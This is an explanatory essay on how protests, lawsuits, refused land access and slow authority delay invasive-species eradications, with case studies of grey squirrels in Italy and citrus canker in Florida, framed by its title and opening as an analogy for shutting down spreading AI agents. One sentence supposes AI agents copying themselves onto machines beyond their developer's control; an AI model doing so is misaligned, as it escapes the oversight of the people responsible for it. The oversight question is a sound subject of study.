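# How public opposition, lawsuits and slow authority cause eradications to fail, and whether shutting down spreading AI agents would meet the same delays

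## Why a delay can end the chance of eradication

An invasive species is an animal, plant or microbe that people have carried, deliberately or by accident, to a region where it did not live before, and that spreads there and does harm. Authorities can try to eradicate it, which means removing every individual from an area that the species cannot quickly re-enter. They can also settle for containment, which means keeping the population within a boundary without trying to remove all of it. The traps or sprays along that boundary have to be maintained and paid for as long as there is a population behind them.

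Eradication appeals mostly because the work ends, but it is possible only for a time. A handful of trappers can remove a few dozen squirrels from one park. Twenty years later, the squirrels' descendants may have spread over a whole region and cost more to remove than any government will pay. The eradication window is the period in which an invading population is still small enough for people to remove all of it with the means they have. Campaigns can miss that window because neighbours object, a court steps in, money comes late or no agency is clearly in charge. A similar problem could arise with AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks by using computers themselves) if they began copying themselves onto machines outside their developer's control.

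### How long a campaign can wait

Suppose an agency discovers N₀ animals. Left alone, the population multiplies by a factor g every year, and the agency can remove at most C animals a year. A population of N animals adds (g − 1)N in a year, so removal gains ground only while C is larger than (g − 1)N. After t years of waiting there are N₀gᵗ animals. The longest delay the agency can afford, T, is the one after which the yearly increase has caught up with C:

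T = ln[C / ((g − 1)N₀)] / ln g

In a hypothetical example, a population of 1,000 animals grows by 50 percent a year (g = 1.5), and trappers can remove 2,000 a year. At first the population adds 500 animals a year, a quarter of what the trappers can remove. After T = ln 4 / ln 1.5, or about 3.4 years, it reaches 4,000 and adds 2,000 a year, as many as the trappers can remove. The table shows the outcome for different starting dates, assuming each year's growth comes before that year's removals.

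| Delay (years) | Animals at the start | Yearly increase | Years of removal needed | Animals removed in all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 500 | 1 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 1,500 | 750 | 2 | 2,375 |
| 2 | 2,250 | 1,125 | 3 | 4,094 |
| 3 | 3,375 | 1,688 | 5 | 9,254 |
| 4 | 5,063 | 2,531 | never succeeds | no limit |

Delay makes eradication harder well before it becomes impossible. After a three-year delay, the agency can still eradicate the population, but it needs five years of trapping instead of one and kills about six times as many animals. People who delay a cull to protect the animals, and then lose, therefore cause more animals to be killed. Robertson, Adriaens and colleagues (2016), in *The large-scale removal of mammalian invasive alien species in Northern Europe*, recommend a rapid response partly for this reason.

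Extra money allows less delay than one might expect. Doubling C lengthens T by ln 2 / ln g, the time the population takes to double, which is 1.7 years here. If the population grew faster, the same agency could wait only one year with g = 2 and not at all with g = 3.

Real campaigns can be harder or easier than this arithmetic suggests. Trappers catch fewer animals a day as the animals become scarce, so C tends to fall near the end of a campaign. But growth slows as a population fills its habitat, and a government can raise C. Britain did so against the coypu, a large South American rodent that had spread through East Anglia. Between 1981 and 1989, trappers removed 34,822 coypus across about 19,000 square kilometres and eradicated the species there, with an effort that Robertson and colleagues put at 192 trapper-years. When people say it is too late to eradicate a species, they usually mean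 that it is too late with the budget available.

The rule that removal must outpace growth is one of three conditions for eradication that Bomford and O'Brien published in 1995. The other two are that no animals come in from outside and that every animal able to breed is exposed to removal. *Restricted access to private properties limits management of invasive alien species* (Bertolino, Vimercati and colleagues, 2021) uses all three to study obstructed campaigns. Starting early does little to help if a tenth of the animals live and breed on land that trappers may not enter, because those animals are still not exposed to removal.

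### What holds campaigns up

In the formula, an obstacle either holds C at zero for a while or keeps it too low. A lawsuit can hold it at zero if the judge grants an injunction, a court order that forbids or compels an action, often before the case is decided. One Italian field trial of squirrel removal led to a criminal case. Permits can also hold C at zero, as can environmental review, a legally required study of a project's effects that an agency must finish before proceeding. The agency can anticipate this review, though, and do some of the work in advance.

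Late funding usually keeps C low without stopping the work. The agency hires too few trappers, or the grant ends with a few animals left and the survivors breed. IPBES, the intergovernmental science body on biodiversity, cites a lack of long-term funding as one of the constraints that make management fail.

Delay caused by divided responsibility is harder to spot because no one announces a halt. When several agencies each hold part of the land or legal power, each can wait for the others. Bertolino and colleagues cite the dispute over rats on Great Barrier Island in New Zealand, where regulators without a clear mandate could put off decisions while residents argued over poison.

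Protest seldom stops a campaign unless a judge, a minister or a householder acts on it. In 2011 British officials began removing monk parakeets from the Isle of Dogs in London and from nearby Borehamwood, without announcing the project publicly. Opponents asked residents not to cooperate, and some residents refused to let staff into their gardens, which set the work back considerably. The delay could be classed as protest or as refused access to land. The distinction matters for preventing similar delays, because a legal power to enter the gardens would have solved the access problem without reducing the anger.

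### What surveys of past campaigns found

Researchers have compared many eradication campaigns to find out what separates success from failure. Their results on delay are less clear than the arithmetic.

*When are eradication campaigns successful* (Pluess, Cannon and colleagues, 2012) tested four common beliefs on 136 campaigns against 75 species of invertebrates, plants and plant diseases. Of these campaigns, 49 percent succeeded. Only the extent of the infestation made a statistically significant difference, with local outbreaks easier to remove than regional or national ones. Reaction time, the months between the species' arrival and the start of the campaign, made no detectable difference.

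Reaction time predicted little even on its own, so the fact that fast responses keep infestations small does not fully explain why speed added little to a model that already included size. The way the team had to measure reaction time may be a better explanation. When nobody knew the date of arrival, they counted from the first record, so a campaign that began within a month of that record would count as a fast response even if the beetle had already spread unnoticed for ten years. Most campaigns were fast by this measure, with 74 percent beginning within a year.

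The same group then enlarged the collection to 173 campaigns against 94 species. *Which Factors Affect the Success or Failure of Eradication Campaigns* (Pluess, Jarošík and colleagues, 2012) switched to classification trees, which repeatedly split the cases by the factor and value that best separate successes from failures. This time speed mattered, and only campaigns that began within about four years were likely to succeed. Size was still the most important factor. Campaigns succeeded against 66.7 percent of infestations below 4,905 hectares and 32.5 percent of those above. Among the large infestations, 46.6 percent of campaigns that began within 11 months succeeded, compared with 15.2 percent of those that began later.

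The direction of the effect is more believable than the exact cut-off points. The method searched 29 candidate factors for these cut-offs, and the tree that produced the 11-month figure classified only about two-thirds of campaigns correctly when the team tested it on cases that had not been used to build it. Both analyses also measure how long people took to begin, so they don't show what happens when a court or a protest halts a campaign already under way.

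*Determinants of successful arthropod eradication programs* (Tobin, Kean and colleagues, 2014) covers a larger set of 672 programmes against insects and their relatives, from 91 countries and dating back to 1890. Of these, 395 succeeded, 110 failed and 167 were unfinished or had no known outcome. Leaving out the unresolved cases gives a success rate of 78 percent, compared with roughly 50 percent in the two earlier analyses. Part of the difference arises because Pluess and her co-authors counted unfinished campaigns as failures. Their method would lower the rate here to 59 percent. Tobin and colleagues also say there is almost certainly a reporting bias in favour of successes, because agencies are reluctant to publicise failures.

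The odds of success also fell modestly with area here, by a factor of 1.3 for every tenfold increase. Ease of detection mattered much more. The odds were about eight times as high for insects that are easy to detect, typically because a scented trap exists for them, as for those that are hard to detect.

Attempts to eradicate mammals succeed even more often. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication as a key island restoration tool* (Spatz and colleagues, 2022) reports 1,550 eradication events on 998 islands, nearly all against mammals. Of the 1,227 completed attempts with no later reinvasion, 88 percent succeeded. The sample for larger land masses is very small. Robertson and colleagues found 15 large removals in Britain, Ireland and Belgium. Twelve succeeded, but three of those were not eradications in the strict sense because animals could return from neighbouring areas.

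### How often the obstacle is social or legal

None of these surveys reports how often protests, lawsuits or refused permission cause an eradication to fail, mostly because nobody recorded the causes in a form that could be counted.

Pluess and colleagues looked for data on cost, manpower and community acceptance. Even rough cost estimates existed for fewer than half of the 173 campaigns, and many of those were based on opinion instead of accounts, so the team left out all three factors. They also asked contributors to rate the coordination between the parties in each campaign. In 148 answers, contributors rated it "well functioning" 120 times, present 27 times and absent once. Yet about half of the campaigns had failed. Coordination may have been good nearly everywhere and something else went wrong, or people may rate their own coordination leniently. With so few bad ratings, the team could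 not test which explanation was right.

The insect database comes closer because it has a free-text field for the reasons a programme failed. The suggested entries include budget limits, a decline in political or social will, and inability to reach or treat every infestation. Tobin and colleagues did not analyse that field. They also excluded every case in which an agency decided against trying, although the database has a field for that too, with "affected agencies are unable to reach a consensus" among the examples. A delay that prevented a campaign from starting would therefore not appear in their failure rate.

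Robertson and colleagues point to weak effort in two of the three failures among large-scale mammal removals. The British campaign against American mink in the 1960s had 77 trapper-years to cover nearly ten times the area of the coypu campaign, which had 192. The attempt to clear grey squirrels from part of Thetford forest used about half a trapper's time each year, and the squirrels in the core area kept increasing. Weak effort is enough to explain both failures without a hostile court ruling. Few details survive of the third failure, a campaign against the edible dormouse in the early 1900s.

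### Land that trappers may not enter

Refused access to private land is the only social obstacle that researchers have reviewed on its own. Bertolino and colleagues found 29 papers that discussed access, and 26 of them reported difficulties. This proportion can't be treated as a failure rate, because the search terms selected papers in which access was an issue and, as the team notes, authors whose neighbours were helpful probably didn't mention it.

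The review gives one set of numbers that approximates a rate. Botanists attempted 30 plant eradications on four of the Galápagos Islands. Four succeeded, and in each case the plants grew on a single owner's land. Six of the other 26 failed because landowners refused permission, so about one project in five failed for this reason. The figure covers only plants in one archipelago, and it would be rash to apply it elsewhere.

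Landowners resisted eradication projects for many reasons. Some had heard nothing about the project until staff asked to enter their land, or they distrusted the authority that was asking. Some doubted that the species did harm or that the campaign could work. Others had a use for the animals. On Great Barrier Island, hunters had almost cleared feral goats from a reserve of about 3,230 hectares, but Māori landowners restricted hunting on some 800 adjoining hectares because they did not want to lose a source of food, and the eradication failed. On the Hawaiian island of Kauai, a single landowner delayed the removal of the coqui, a noisy invasive frog, for many years.

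Bertolino and colleagues describe three cases from their own work, all involving the American grey squirrel, which displaces the native red squirrel in Italy. In the Adda area of Lombardy, trappers had cleared three neighbouring districts by 2014, after two years' work. In the next district, the owner of an estate of about six hectares refused to let the trappers in or even meet them. The owner rented the estate out for weddings and company parties and thought the squirrels were an attraction. Elsewhere in Lombardy, an international foundation refused access to its land, citing its guests' security and privacy. At least 60 percent of a small local squirrel population lived there. The foundation's neighbours then saw no point in cooperating, and the eradication never began. In Perugia, in Umbria, a financial institution's refusal delayed trapping in one district by 15 months.

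Some countries have the obvious remedy when owners refuse access, which is a legal power to enter private property. New Zealand declared the large white butterfly an "unwanted organism" in 2001, which gave authorised staff the right to search and treat private property. According to *Eradicating the large white butterfly from New Zealand eliminates a threat to endemic Brassicaceae*, that right was significant for the campaign, which eradicated the butterfly. Italy passed a law in 2017 that lets authorities secure access, but it came too late for the attempts in Lombardy and Umbria. Bertolino and colleagues want such powers to be available for hard cases but not used generally, because forcing entry to one property loses the goodwill that leads other owners to grant access.

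### Testing whether the delay was to blame

Since the databases leave out the causes, most of what anyone knows about obstruction comes from histories of single campaigns, and the people who ran the campaigns wrote many of those. A manager whose project failed has an obvious motive to blame a landowner or a judge before a late start, a thin budget or bad traps. The manager may still be right. Three questions, which together make up the delay test, help to tell:

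1. Was eradication feasible before the halt?
2. Would the agency have carried it out without the halt?
3. Did the population outgrow the campaign during the halt?

A delay ended the chance of eradication only if the answer to all three questions is yes. For the first, success against a similar population nearby is good evidence that eradication was feasible. The second depends on whether the money, staff and permits were in place on the day the work stopped. Answering the third requires counts of the animals from before and after the delay, and often nobody made them.

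Perugia meets the first two conditions but not the third. In a neighbouring district, where the main owner let the trappers in, they found no squirrels left by October 2018, so the method worked and the team had the means to use it. But the squirrels did not multiply beyond the team's ability to remove them, since their density across the Perugia area fell from 3.37 per hectare in 2015 to 0.38 in 2017, despite the 15 months lost in one district. The European grant ran out in 2018 with the job unfinished. The refusal of access made the campaign slower and more expensive, and left its managers looking for new money.

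At the wedding estate, the owner's permanent refusal, rather than a delay, very probably caused the failure. Eradication looked feasible there, and the trappers were already working next door, but the owner never let them in. The estate remained a refuge from which squirrels moved back into one of the cleared districts. The refusal broke the condition that every breeding animal be exposed to removal, and a faster campaign would have been refused too. On the foundation's land, the answers to the first two questions also seem to be yes, since the population was small and the trappers were ready. But Bertolino and colleagues give no later count of the squirrels, so the third question stays open.

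## Grey squirrels in Italy: a trial that became a criminal case

The squirrels in Lombardy and Perugia descend from fairly recent releases. Italy's oldest and largest population of grey squirrels began in 1948, when someone brought two pairs from Washington, DC, and released them at Stupinigi, just outside Turin. Their descendants stayed in the woods there for about twenty years, then spread across the Piedmont plain.

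*A grey future for Europe* (Bertolino, Cordero di Montezemolo and colleagues, 2014) reconstructs the spread from old records, questionnaires to gamekeepers and farmers, and later surveys. The area for 1970 comes from Italy's national management plan, *Piano di gestione nazionale dello Scoiattolo grigio (Sciurus carolinensis)* (Bertolino, La Morgia and Genovesi, 2023). The growth rates are calculated from the areas.

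| Year | Range in Piedmont (km²) | Average yearly growth since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | about 12 | |
| 1990 | 220 | 16% |
| 2000 | 881 | 15% |
| 2010 | 2,016 | 9% |

The spread looks slow at first and then fast, mostly because the occupied area grew by a steady percentage, which adds more square kilometres as the area gets larger. Well before anyone went to court, the edge of the range also began to advance faster, from 0.33 kilometres a year before 1990 to about 0.6 afterwards, probably because the squirrels had reached country with larger woods.

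By 2010 the native red squirrel had vanished from 120 of the 194 two-kilometre-wide map squares where observers had recorded it earlier. Bertolino and his co-authors know of no wood in the area that lost its red squirrels without greys present. The greys compete with the reds for food but don't attack them. They digest acorns better and dig up the seeds that reds bury for the winter, so young reds grow less well and fewer survive. In Britain the greys also carry a pox virus that kills reds, but researchers who tested greys in Piedmont and Lombardy found no sign of it.

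### Eight days of trapping

The National Wildlife Institute, then the Italian government's agency for wildlife research, recommended eradication in 1989 and warned two ministries and the local administrations. The institute and the University of Turin did not propose a plan until 1996. *Environmental wrongs and animal rights* (2015), an unsigned paper on the dispute, describes the plan's three steps. Researchers would first map the squirrels with hair-tubes, which collect a few hairs from any animal that crawls through. They would then try to clear one small population. If this showed that eradication was possible, the local authorities would remove the squirrels from all of Piedmont.

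In April 1997 the institute met some of the animal rights groups that opposed the plan. It rejected their alternatives but agreed to a gentler method. Trappers would catch the squirrels alive and check the traps often. A vet would supervise while each squirrel was anaesthetised with halothane gas and then given an overdose. Most of the non-governmental organisations accepted this, but a few still refused.

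Genovesi, who coordinated the trial and became one of the two defendants in the criminal case, describes what followed in *The grey squirrel in Italy* (2000). The team chose Racconigi, a fenced park of 150 hectares that was closed to the public. They estimated its population at about 350 squirrels by marking some and counting how many were caught again. Trapping began in May 1997, with 150 traps baited with maize. Over eight days in two sessions, the team caught 188 squirrels and no other animals. Each squirrel lost consciousness in less than a minute.

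This was quick work, but it left open how long it would take to remove the remaining squirrels. Trappers usually estimate that from how the catch falls as animals become scarce. Genovesi plotted the catch of each session against the running total and found only a weak relationship (R² = 0.16, where 1 is a perfect fit). The work stopped before trappers reached the last squirrels, which are the hardest to catch, so it didn't show how much effort a full eradication takes.

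### Research or pest control

In June 1997 three animal rights groups took Genovesi and the director of the institute to court, and the trapping stopped. The charges were damage to state property, cruelty to animals and illegal hunting.

The property charge rested on the rule that wild animals in Italy belong to the state. In response, an environment ministry official testified that the trial eradication protected the red squirrel, which was also state property. The cruelty charge concerned two nursing females that the team had killed.

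The charge of illegal hunting was the hardest to decide. The institute was the body that authorised wildlife research, so it needed no permission to do its own, but it had no power to carry out pest control. Petrachi (2021), in *Sciurus Carolinensis goes to Europe*, explains that a national act of 1992 required the institute's approval for plans to control wildlife, while a Piedmont act of 1996 left the control itself to the provinces. Neither act covered the eradication of an introduced species. Killing some 200 squirrels was therefore illegal hunting if it counted as pest control rather than research.

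Both readings are defensible. The team was measuring things nobody in Italy had measured, including how well the traps and the anaesthetic worked and whether the squirrels carried the virus, and it is hard to test whether trapping can clear a wood without trying to clear one. But it had also removed more than half of the park's squirrels as a step in a plan to eradicate the species. If Petrachi is right about the law, the province could probably have avoided the question by ordering the trapping itself, with the institute's approval.

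In December 1999 the judge acquitted the two officials of damaging state property and convicted them of illegal hunting and cruelty. The sentence was a fine of about $1,500 and 20 days in jail, which the judge commuted to a further $750. The appeal court acquitted both officials in July 2000, although Genovesi had expected the appeal to take years.

The case drew a lot of publicity even though the penalty was small. Giorgio Celli backed the groups during the trial. He was an entomologist who presented a popular wildlife programme and had won a seat in the European Parliament for the Greens. Some news reports called the anaesthetic a gas chamber and a Nazi method. The groups also asked the prime minister to suspend the two officials and close the institute.

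### Whether the case cost Italy its chance

Bertolino and Genovesi (2003), in *Spread and attempted eradication of the grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Italy*, blame the lawsuit for the failed eradication. They say the trial had shown that eradication was feasible, but the squirrels expanded their range during the three-year suspension, and by the time it ended eradication was no longer practical. The delay test supports only part of this account.

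Trappers could almost certainly have cleared Racconigi, but the squirrels' range in Piedmont was much larger. Nobody published an area for 1997, but if the range grew steadily between 1990 and 2000, it covered about 580 square kilometres that year, several hundred times the size of the park. That doesn't rule out eradication, since the British coypu campaign covered a far larger area. Genovesi also reports that the squirrels lived in scattered woods on a limited number of estates and villas, which gave trappers fewer places to visit but meant that a handful of owners could have blocked them. Eradication across the region was plausible if someone paid for it and the owners agreed, but eight days of trapping in a fenced park had not shown that it was feasible.

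It is much less likely that the authorities would have gone ahead. The plan left the main eradication to local administrations, and Genovesi mentions neither a budget for it nor a commitment from them. They had known about the problem since 1989. Nobody resumed the campaign after the acquittal. *Introduction of the American grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Europe* (Bertolino, 2008) describes a 2006 plan to eradicate a separate population along the Ticino river, near Switzerland. That plan was still under consideration two years later. The next coordinated trapping in Piedmont began in May 2012. The criminal case accounts for three of the fifteen years between the two efforts.

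The case may have discouraged action even after it ended. A provincial official who had watched two colleagues go through a criminal trial had a good reason to leave squirrels alone, even though the two had won on appeal. That could explain some of the inaction after 2000, but not the inaction in the seven years before 1996.

At the same steady growth rate, the squirrels' range would have grown by about half between 1997 and 2000, while the campaign was halted. Where they spread may have mattered more than how much ground they gained. In 1997, Genovesi writes, the squirrels were still at least seven kilometres from the continuous forests of the Alps, and by 1999 or 2000 they had reached the mountains' edge. At an average advance of 0.6 kilometres a year, they would have covered only about two kilometres in that time. Some squirrels must have moved much faster than average, been carried by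 people, or been missed by the earlier surveys.

Growth was only one of the reasons for giving up. Bertolino writes that after a survey in 1999 eradication was considered impracticable "for logistical, political and social reasons". The lawsuit clearly ended the trial eradication, and it probably removed whatever chance there was of a campaign across Piedmont soon afterwards. But that chance was never good, and one of the people who say the lawsuit destroyed it was a defendant in the case.

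Even complete success in Piedmont would have left grey squirrels elsewhere in Italy. People had released them in Genoa in 1966 and in the Ticino valley in 1994, and the population in Perugia dates from around 2000. Bertolino et al. (2014) count at least 20 separate introductions. The Italian Ministry of the Environment's *Eradication and trade of the American grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) (Italy)* (2015) records that pet shops could sell the animals until 2013, when a ban on trade and ownership came into force. Because sales were still legal in 1997, the government was presumably not committed to eradicating the species then.

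Pressure from abroad also worked slowly. In 1998 the institute and the environment ministry took the halted eradication to the Bern Convention, a European wildlife treaty. The complaint, listed in the Council of Europe's *Sciurus vulgaris in Italy*, was unusual because two Italian state bodies were complaining about events in Italy. The treaty's standing committee called on Italy to act in 1999, 2005 and 2007. It opened a case for a possible breach in 2008 and closed it in 2016, according to the Council of Europe's *Eradication and trade of the American Grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis)*. In 2009, while the case was open, the ministry got three regions, the universities and the wildlife institute's successor to sign an agreement on who would do what, which nobody had settled before Racconigi.

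### Forecasts for the Alps, France and Switzerland

Much of the alarm over the halt came from computer models. These use a map of the woods and the squirrels' birth and death rates to simulate, year by year, how the animals breed and move from one wood to the next. Genovesi cited a 1999 model in which the squirrels colonised the Alps by 2007. That date was too early, since Bertolino and his co-authors still described the squirrels as approaching the Alpine valleys in 2014. The national plan reports a confirmed presence in one of these valleys, the Val Pellice, in 2016.

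A later simulation covered the hundred years from 1996. In its worse scenario, Bertolino wrote in 2008, grey squirrels would reach France and Switzerland within 20 to 30 years. That means between 2016 and 2026 if counted from 1996, or between 2028 and 2038 if counted from 2008. In early 2023 Italy was still the only country in continental Europe with established grey squirrels, so counting from 1996, the spread was behind the worse scenario. Bertolino, Lurz and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting the spread of the American grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Europe*, also simulated removing two of the three populations then known, which would probably delay the invasion of Switzerland but not that of France.

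The squirrels have spread more slowly in Piedmont than in Ireland or England, where one estimate puts the advance at 7.7 kilometres a year. Bertolino and his co-authors suggest two reasons. First, the population descends from only four animals, and its members seem less inclined to travel. Second, the woods that the squirrels colonised in the 1990s were about a kilometre apart on average, but a grey squirrel can make out a wood from no more than 300 to 400 metres away.

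People have spread the squirrels faster than the animals have spread on their own. The national plan lists 34 separate clusters in Lombardy and an expanding population around Padua, in the Veneto. In 2021 a response team removed six squirrels from a new site in Friuli-Venezia Giulia, in the far north-east. The site is hundreds of kilometres from Turin, and models of squirrels moving from wood to wood would not have predicted any there.

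The plan puts the squirrels' range in Piedmont at "over 2,000" square kilometres in both 2012 and 2015, and gives no later figure. The spread may have slowed, or nobody may have measured the range again. A Regione Piemonte table from 2023 or later describes the species as widespread in the provinces of Turin, Cuneo and Alessandria. The policy there is containment, which means keeping the squirrels out of places they haven't reached.

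That policy was also slow to arrive. In July 2016 the European Union put the grey squirrel on its list of invasive species, which obliged Italy to manage it. Bertolino, La Morgia and Genovesi (2020) wrote a first version of the national plan, *Piano nazionale di gestione dello Scoiattolo grigio (Sciurus carolinensis)*, in May 2020. The final text followed in February 2023, and the permanent conference of the state and the regions approved it that March (Conferenza Stato-Regioni, *Parere, ai sensi dell'articolo 22, comma 1, del decreto legislativo 15 dicembre*, 2023). The animal protection group OIPA immediately asked the ministry for a hearing and for a plan without bloodshed, according to VareseNews' *L'Organizzazione per la protezione animali chiede che non sia "cruento" il piano* (2023).

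### The case against killing the squirrels

Perry (2004), in *Animal Rights and Environmental Wrongs*, cited the Italian dispute as an example of animal rights groups successfully opposing an eradication. Most animal rights advocates hold that an animal has a right to live out its natural life, and that people may kill it only in extreme cases such as self-defence. In their view, a grey squirrel in Racconigi has the same right as a native animal. Conservation biologists, by contrast, accept the deaths of individual animals in order to save a species.

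The obvious difficulty for this position is that leaving the greys alone also harms individual red squirrels, whose young fail to survive. An opponent of killing the greys can reply that killing an animal is worse than letting another lose a competition for food, just as many people think killing a person is worse than failing to save one. Someone who cares only about the total number of early deaths would have to count those of both species, and nobody has. The two camps therefore disagree about ethics as well as facts. But *Environmental wrongs and animal rights* points out that the groups did not want the red squirrel to disappear either, and this left some room for compromise.

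The groups suggested shipping the squirrels back to North America or neutering the whole population, but the institute rejected both options, largely because of the cost. The unsigned paper criticises conservation biologists for this habit of treating the cheapest method as the only feasible one. It compares the squirrels with a colony of fruit bats that was damaging rare trees in Melbourne's botanic gardens. Protests stopped a cull there, and in 2003 the authorities used noise to drive the bats out instead. The colony left within two weeks, though not for the site the authorities had prepared. Perry and Perry (2008), in *Improving Interactions between Animal Rights Groups and Conservation Biologists*, report that similar opposition also halted the eradication of mute swans in Vermont.

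The comparison with the bats makes the case against the squirrel plan look stronger than it was. The bats were a threatened native species, so moving them elsewhere in Australia was enough. Grey squirrels released elsewhere in Italy would have started another invasion unless someone sterilised them first, and by 1997 nobody in Italy had tried sterilising a whole population. The paper's claim that relocation could have "ensured the success of the campaign" is therefore too confident.

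The complaint about the suckling females was stronger. If a mother is trapped and killed in May, her young probably starve in the nest, even if she was anaesthetised first. Trapping outside the breeding season would have avoided much of this but caused some delay.

The objectors also did better by their own standard than one might expect. A delay leads to more killing only if the authorities later finish the eradication, and in Piedmont they didn't. Trappers there removed 334 grey squirrels between 2012 and 2015, surely far fewer than an eradication across the region would have killed. Anyone who counts only the greys killed by people can fairly call the lawsuit a success, but it left the red squirrels worse off.

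### Sterilisation in a city park

Trapping resumed under EC-SQUARE, a project co-financed by LIFE, the European Union's environment fund. Its managers remembered Racconigi and planned for opposition. They aimed to contain the large population in Piedmont and eradicate smaller ones where they could. In Lombardy, trappers removed 2,220 introduced squirrels from 80 sites, clearing some sites completely. The total apparently includes some squirrels of a second species, which had come within five kilometres of Switzerland. Across the three regions, the project cleared grey squirrels from about 3,000 hectares of woodland, according to Regions4's *EC-SQUARE* (2019).

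Opponents went to court again, appealing three times to the regional administrative court and twice to the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, but this time the permits stayed in force. The regions, provinces, parks and national wildlife agency had all taken part in authorising the work, so opponents could no longer argue that the wrong body was doing it. In December 2015 a national law also stated that authorities could eradicate introduced species, which closed the legal gap that had led to Genovesi's prosecution.

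The third region was Liguria, where the squirrels lived in a city park at Genoa Nervi and visitors fed them by hand. A 2011 survey estimated the population at 197, with a range of 132 to 294. The managers thought that killing the squirrels there could bring down the entire project, so they had them caught, sterilised and released in other, isolated parks in the city, as objectors had long proposed.

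In *A new National Action Plan for the management of the grey squirrel*, Bertolino compares the first 188 animals caught at Genoa with the 188 at Racconigi.

| | Racconigi | Genoa Nervi |
|---|---|---|
| Squirrels removed | 188 | 188 |
| What happened to them | killed | sterilised and released |
| Days of trapping | 8 | 60 |
| Trappers | 2 | 4 |
| Trap-days (traps × days) | 1,044 | 1,296 |

Each squirrel at Genoa took only about a quarter more trap-days to catch. The delay came from the surgery, because the trappers could catch only as many squirrels as the vets had time to operate on, so they set about 22 traps a day instead of 130. The operations cost about €100 per squirrel, or €30,000 in all, which is not much for a city. The delay mattered more than the money, because squirrels can breed until they have been operated on.

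By March 2015 the team had removed 324 squirrels, more than the highest estimate of the population, and by September 2018 it had removed another 57. Either the original count was too low, the animals kept breeding during the work, or both. The national plan describes the eradication at Genoa as nearly complete, with trapping still going on. The method suits a few hundred squirrels in one park, but a population spread over hundreds of square kilometres would require many vets and enough isolated parks to hold the treated animals.

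Moving the squirrels instead of killing them didn't prevent opposition either. Lioy, Marsan and colleagues (2019), in *The management of the introduced grey squirrel seen through the eyes of the media*, collected 166 news items about the project over four years and judged 52 positive, 52 negative and 62 neutral. Half of the items dealt with Liguria, where nobody was killing squirrels. Another 29 dealt with Lombardy, where trappers killed thousands, and seven with Piedmont. Reporters called the move to other parks a deportation, and some wrote of extermination. Residents were upset about losing squirrels they thought of as their own, even if the animals lived.

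Lioy and colleagues also report that half of the negative items concerned Liguria, but so did half of all the coverage, so this is weak evidence that the region was especially hostile. A single journalist wrote 19 of the articles, 58 percent of them negative, which makes the local mood hard to judge from the press.

In early 2014 the project began a new publicity campaign in Liguria, focused on saving the red squirrel. The number of negative local articles fell between March 2013 and September 2014. This decline began before the campaign, though the project team, assessing its own work, credits the campaign for it. In December 2014 a car killed one of the sterilised squirrels, and the negative coverage returned.

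### Perugia

The project in Perugia went back to killing squirrels but took more account of residents. *Eradicating the grey squirrel Sciurus carolinensis from urban areas*, by La Morgia, Paoloni and Genovesi (the former defendant from Racconigi), describes how staff chose where to trap. They divided the area into small units and scored each with a probability-based decision model that combined squirrel density, the links between woods and the type of built-up area. Then they added residents' support, which they measured by writing to households, going door to door to ask permission to enter, and recording who agreed. Where support was low, trapping scored as less worthwhile, and the plan shifted slightly. Many of the probabilities were the staff's own estimates, so the model's main effect was to make them consider consent before they set the traps.

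*From invasion to eradication* (La Morgia, Paoloni and colleagues, 2023) estimates that about 1,510 grey squirrels lived around the city in 2015 (95 percent confidence interval 1,096 to 1,924). Between February 2016 and September 2018 the team removed 1,070, killing most with carbon dioxide and sterilising some, which it released in city parks. The 1,070 removed were only 71 percent of the central estimate, but later monitoring found few squirrels, and the team estimates that the true share was 82 to 98 percent. The greys' range shrank from 36.9 square kilometres to 3, while the area occupied by red squirrels grew from 19 to 57.

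The Umbria region kept trapping after the European grant ended in 2018. By 2023, La Morgia and colleagues had no evidence that a grey squirrel population survived around Perugia.

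## Citrus canker in Florida and Xylella in Apulia: felling trees that look healthy

Unlike the trappers in Perugia, who could recognise the animals they were after, inspectors fighting a plant disease often can't tell which trees are infected. A tree can carry bacteria for weeks or months, and pass them on, before its leaves show any sign. If crews fell only the trees that look sick, they miss the newest infections. Eradication programmes therefore fell every tree of a susceptible species within a set distance of a sick one. Many of these trees are healthy, but nobody can tell the owners which ones.

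Between 1995 and 2006, Florida felled healthy-looking trees to try to eradicate citrus canker. Italy did the same in Apulia, in the southeast of the country, against *Xylella fastidiosa*, a bacterium that kills olive trees. Owners in both places demanded better proof and went to court. Both programmes had to stop felling for months, and neither eradicated its disease.

### From 125 feet to 1,900

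Citrus canker blemishes fruit but leaves it edible. It also strips leaves and, in severe cases, kills the tree. Wind-driven rain, tools and machinery carry the bacteria from tree to tree. Florida's growers also feared for their markets, because a quarantine would stop them from selling fresh fruit to other states and abroad.

*Citrus canker* (Gottwald, Graham and Schubert, 2002) describes the disease's return to Florida, which had declared it eradicated in 1933 and again in 1994. The second declaration was probably wrong, because the strain that reappeared in the same county in 1997 was genetically indistinguishable from the earlier one. A different strain had meanwhile reached Miami, where people trapping fruit flies found it in gardens near the airport in 1995, two or three years after it probably arrived. *Citrus canker* gives the infected area as 36 square kilometres, while the Florida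 Senate's *Interim Mandatory Review, Citrus Canker Exposed Trees, Section 581.184(1)(b), Florida Statutes* (2004) gives about 130.

Florida and the US Department of Agriculture began a joint eradication programme. They treated every citrus tree within 125 feet (38 metres) of an infected one as exposed, relying on research in Argentina that had found bacteria up to 32 metres from infected trees. At first crews only pruned the exposed trees, but many of those later fell ill, and from 1997 crews felled all exposed trees.

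The Argentine distance was much too short for Miami. In January 1996 a rainstorm with tornadoes crossed the infected area, and by midsummer canker had spread about ten kilometres to the north-east. The Asian citrus leafminer, an insect that reached Florida in 1993, made matters worse by tunnelling under the surface of young leaves. The wounds it makes stay open for 10 to 14 days, while wounds from wind or pruning close in about one day. A hundredth of the usual dose of bacteria, or less, is enough to infect leafminer wounds.

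Residents objected to losing healthy trees to a programme that wasn't working. In March 1998 Florida's agriculture commissioner stopped the felling of exposed trees for a year so that Tim Gottwald, a plant pathologist at the US Department of Agriculture, could measure how far canker spread in gardens.

*Geo-referenced spatiotemporal analysis of the urban citrus canker epidemic in Florida* (2002) reports a study that mapped 18,769 garden citrus trees in five parts of Miami and estimated when each infected tree had caught the disease. For every new infection, the researchers measured the distance to the nearest tree that already had canker. This is the minimum distance the bacteria could have spread, because they may have come from a tree farther away. In the first four 30-day periods, the longest distances ranged from 12 to 3,474 metres, depending on the area and the period.

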